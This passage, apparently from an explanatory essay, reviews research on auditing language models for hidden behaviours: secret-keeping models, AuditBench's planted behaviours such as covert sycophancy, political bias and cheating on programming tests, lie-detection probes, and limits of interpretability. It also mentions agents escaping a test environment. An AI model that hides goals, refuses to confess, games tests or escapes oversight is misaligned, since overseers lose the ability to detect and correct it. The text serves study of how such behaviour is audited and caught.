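- **A word.** The model hints at a secret word such as "gold", as in the tests of Activation Oracles. The subject model was Gemma 2 9B and the auditor was Gemma 3 4B, which had one guess.
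- **The user's gender.** The model answers as if it knew the user was a woman, for example by recommending the iron intake for women, but says it has no idea. The models were the same, and the auditor again had one guess.
- **An encoded instruction.** The prompt contains an ordinary request and a second instruction, such as "reply in Polish", written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a meaningless-looking string. The model follows both but won't reveal the second. The subject model was Llama 3.3 70B and the auditor was Llama 3.1 8B, which had five guesses.

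The auditor always saw a question and the model's answer. In some trials it also saw a list of words or descriptions that an automated tool had extracted from the model's activations. One tool, the logit lens, shows which words the model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Another lists the words whose stored representations are closest to the activations, and a third lists active sparse autoencoder features.

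The researchers compared these with black-box methods. A prefill supplies the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. User persona sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because it may have learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant.

The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender. For the encoded instruction, it shows how close the best of the five guesses came, as judged by GPT-4. Each "best" entry is the highest score among several tools.

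| What the auditor saw | Word | Encoded instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an ordinary question | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| The same, plus best evidence from internals | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| The same, but internals from the model before it had the secret | 29.9 | 27.4 | 50.0 |
| Answer to a demand for the secret | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, plus best evidence from internals | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
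| The same, plus best black-box trick | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Internals helped a lot in most cases, and the third row shows that they helped because they contained information about the secret, not just because they gave the auditor more to read. But the "best" entries overstate how useful any single tool is, because different tools did best for different secrets. Feature descriptions were the best evidence for gender but lowered the score on the encoded instruction from 23.7 to 19.9. An auditor who didn't already know the secret would have trouble telling which tool to trust.

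The capability gap was smaller than the parameter counts suggest. Gemma 3 is a generation newer than Gemma 2, so the 4B auditor may not have been weaker than the 9B model. The two Llama models are a better test. Cywiński and colleagues chose the 8B auditor because it can't decode Base64 and its subject can. When the auditor saw only the subject's refusal to reveal the instruction, it scored 13.4, and evidence from the internals raised the score to 52.2. The auditor was reading the result of a computation it couldn't have done itself, which the experiments with activation verbalizers had not tested.

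This is still an easy case. A few lines of code can decode Base64, and an 8B model can easily understand the decoded instruction. The auditor also knew in advance to look for an encoded instruction. The experiment shows that access can make up for a missing skill, but it doesn't show that access can help an auditor that lacks the concept it needs.

When the model refused to name its secret word, neither reading its internals nor using black-box techniques helped much. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using the word, so the word often isn't in the activations. White-box access shows only what the model computes on the current input, so the auditor still has to find an input that makes the model use its secret.

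Two further details affect how far the results can be trusted. In an earlier draft, the white-box tools looked much better at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained the models on only a few hundred examples, which biased the activations towards the secret, and they corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. They also had to split up the evidence for the gender and instruction tests, because 200 feature descriptions at once might have confused a small auditor. A weak auditor may therefore need someone to organise its evidence as well as supply it.

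### Fourteen hidden behaviours

AuditBench, a collection of models that Sheshadri and colleagues released, allows a broader comparison. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to praise everything that Anthropic researchers show the model but treat other people normally, and another is to subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They also trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that penalised confessions directly. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

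The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the subject model, and in most trials it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It makes the subject model continue raw text without the usual chat format, using up to 100 varied openings written by a second AI model. Similar tools for prefills and user persona sampling reached 51.6% and 53.2%.

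White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. One of the five, which pushes the subject model's activations toward honesty, did 11 points worse than chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models trained with conversations, white-box tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they did three to four points worse than chat alone.

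These results don't settle how much white-box access helps, because the white-box tools were harder to direct at a suspected behaviour. The agent could give the best black-box tools a hint about what to investigate, but the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the Activation Oracles always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts. One model behaved oddly only with Anthropic researchers, and its activations on prompts that didn't mention them may have contained no sign of this. No white-box tool helped with that model, whereas user persona sampling found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the model kept writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

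Where the general prompts did touch on the hidden behaviour, reading the internals could make a large difference. On one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 attempts with sparse autoencoder features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with Activation Oracles. With the best black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

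### Good evidence and the wrong guess

Several tools produced useful evidence but didn't make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often used tools badly or not at all. When it had a tool that made the subject model continue raw text, but had to write the openings itself, it never used the tool in two thirds of its attempts. With prefills, it often supplied words that the model would probably have said anyway. Having a second model write many varied openings fixed much of this. The second model was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the improvement from about 35% to 58% came from organising the work better rather than from using a more capable auditor.

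Misleading evidence drew agents away from better ideas. One tool gave them summaries of conversations that another auditing program had held with the subject model. Agents that read the summaries questioned the subject about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, for example that the model wanted to preserve itself. Overall, agents with the summaries did slightly worse than agents with chat alone (30.9% against 35.5%). Pushing models towards honesty caused a similar problem by making them admit to misbehaviour that nobody had planted.

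Even accurate evidence didn't always lead the agents to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the known tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. This was explicit in the summaries, but the agents mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that verifying a hypothesis against evidence is easy, while coming up with the right one is hard.

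A more capable auditor would probably be better at finding the right hypothesis and ignoring misleading leads, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. But they tested only one auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is newer and generally more capable than the model it audited, Llama 3.3 70B. In these failures, a stronger model was auditing a weaker one, and a weaker auditor would presumably find the task harder.

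Newer work provides only some of the missing evidence. *How to train your model organism* (2026) ran a similar game on medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The agent had 15 turns, and each reading from an interpretability tool used two. With chat alone, the agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily a model expressed its bias in words. Chat is therefore least useful for models that rarely express their bias, which are the ones an auditor has most reason to inspect from the inside.

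*DeepFact* (2026) does vary the auditor's capability, but the task is checking facts in research reports. AI agents first judged a set of claims separately, then one agent saw another's judgments alongside its own and decided between them. Weaker agents auditing stronger ones did about as well as stronger agents auditing weaker ones, and in every pairing the result improved on the audited agent's own judgments. The researchers think the available evidence limited the auditors more than their skill did, and that finding new evidence still depended on stronger agents. This supports the view that a weak auditor can check a claim once someone has stated it and gathered the evidence. However, the evidence here was ordinary text, which both agents can read, unlike activations.

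### Lie detectors with 30,000 parameters

A much simpler auditor can succeed if its target is specified exactly. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe had at most 30,000 parameters for each of eight levels of access, which ranged from the text of the reply to six of the model's layers. Even the largest probe was about 100,000 times smaller than the smallest language model.

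More broadly, they wanted to find out whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power, because companies often resist giving access. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

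Access to internals only slightly reduced auditors' error in estimating how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people. Extra queries and larger probes helped most, which makes sense because the difference is defined by the classifier's outputs. Access helped far more in catching a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, however much data or computing power it had.

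To test lie detection, the researchers used conversations in which someone asks a language model whether a statement is true. In some, a hidden instruction tells the model to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model answers wrongly after such an instruction but normally answers correctly. The score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

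Probes without access to any hidden layer scored about 0.73 with 100 example conversations and 0.90 with 3,000. With access to the layer closest to the output, they scored 0.92 and 0.98. On average, then, 30 times as much data didn't quite make up for lacking that layer. Further layers added almost nothing, and a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035, so an auditor of this kind needs some access to the hidden layers but very little capability.

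The probes did much worse on other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a model changes its usual answer under pressure from a user who wants to cause harm. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on this test. More data often made this problem worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the effect of being told to lie, which wouldn't appear in a model that lies without being told to.

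Recognising a known signal is much easier than finding an unknown one because the people who trained the probes had already decided what counts as a lie and labelled thousands of examples. The probe only had to find a pattern that separated the lies from the rest. An auditor searching for an unknown flaw has no labels and may not have thought of that kind of flaw. Labels also become harder to get as the capability gap grows. People would have to train the probe on cases they can judge, as with the reporter for the vault, and hope that it also works on cases they can't. The fall to 0.67 shows that it may not, even when people can tell which answers are lies.

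### How reliable could any of this be?

Neel Nanda argues that interpretability has weaknesses as serious as those of behavioural tests. He thinks people see the problems with behavioural tests but overlook those with interpretability when they argue that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own thinking. He once found this common argument for reading internals convincing. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable against superintelligence without a breakthrough, and suggests that "highly reliable" might mean roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

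Nanda's main reason is that auditors miss things and can't tell how much. Current tools capture only part of what a network represents. Networks also seem to contain a few tidy mechanisms and a huge number of messy special cases. He guesses that deception would be among the tidy ones. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be strong evidence, but failing to find one proves little, because nobody knows whether understanding 90% or even 99.99% of the network would be enough. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that auditors can't read it with these tools.

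Nanda still wants auditors to use interpretability, as one of several imperfect safeguards. Reading a model's internals is worthwhile even when it is no more accurate than behavioural tests, as long as the two methods fail in different cases. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective.

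One reader objected that probes had already detected deception with 95 to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if they stayed above 99% on unfamiliar situations and new generations of models. Later results from Goyal and colleagues support him.

Another reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the unexplained remainder, along with anything that might be hidden in it. Someone else replied that existing explanations cover at most 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of networks they try to explain. Nanda added that the "understood" part could still carry information nobody had noticed, for example in the exact sizes of the activations.

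A third objection was that experiments like these may underestimate how much access to internals helps. Companies put far more effort into making real chatbots sound friendly than researchers put into their test models, so what a real chatbot says may be a worse guide to what it computes. AuditBench partly tests this, because some of its models were trained more strongly against confessing. If the objection were right, white-box tools should have gained an advantage on those models, but they did worse than chat alone. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because the tools may have been poor and the training was much lighter than a commercial chatbot's.

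The exchange most relevant to weak auditors was about chess. A reader pointed out that a person can beat Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, if Stockfish starts without its queen. Access to a model's internals might be a similar head start. Nanda replied that Stockfish didn't train for such games, whereas a superintelligence would know about interpretability and could plan around it. Others mentioned a version of the chess program Leela that had trained to play without its queen, and one person who had played it many times reported a poor record against it. Another participant said everyone agrees that a large enough advantage lets the weaker side win, but it is hard to judge how large it has to be.

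Goyal and colleagues vary access, data and computing power together to find combinations that give equally good audits, and they note that the same method could cover other resources. If researchers also varied the auditor's capability, they could measure how much weaker an auditor with white-box access could be and still match one that can only send queries.
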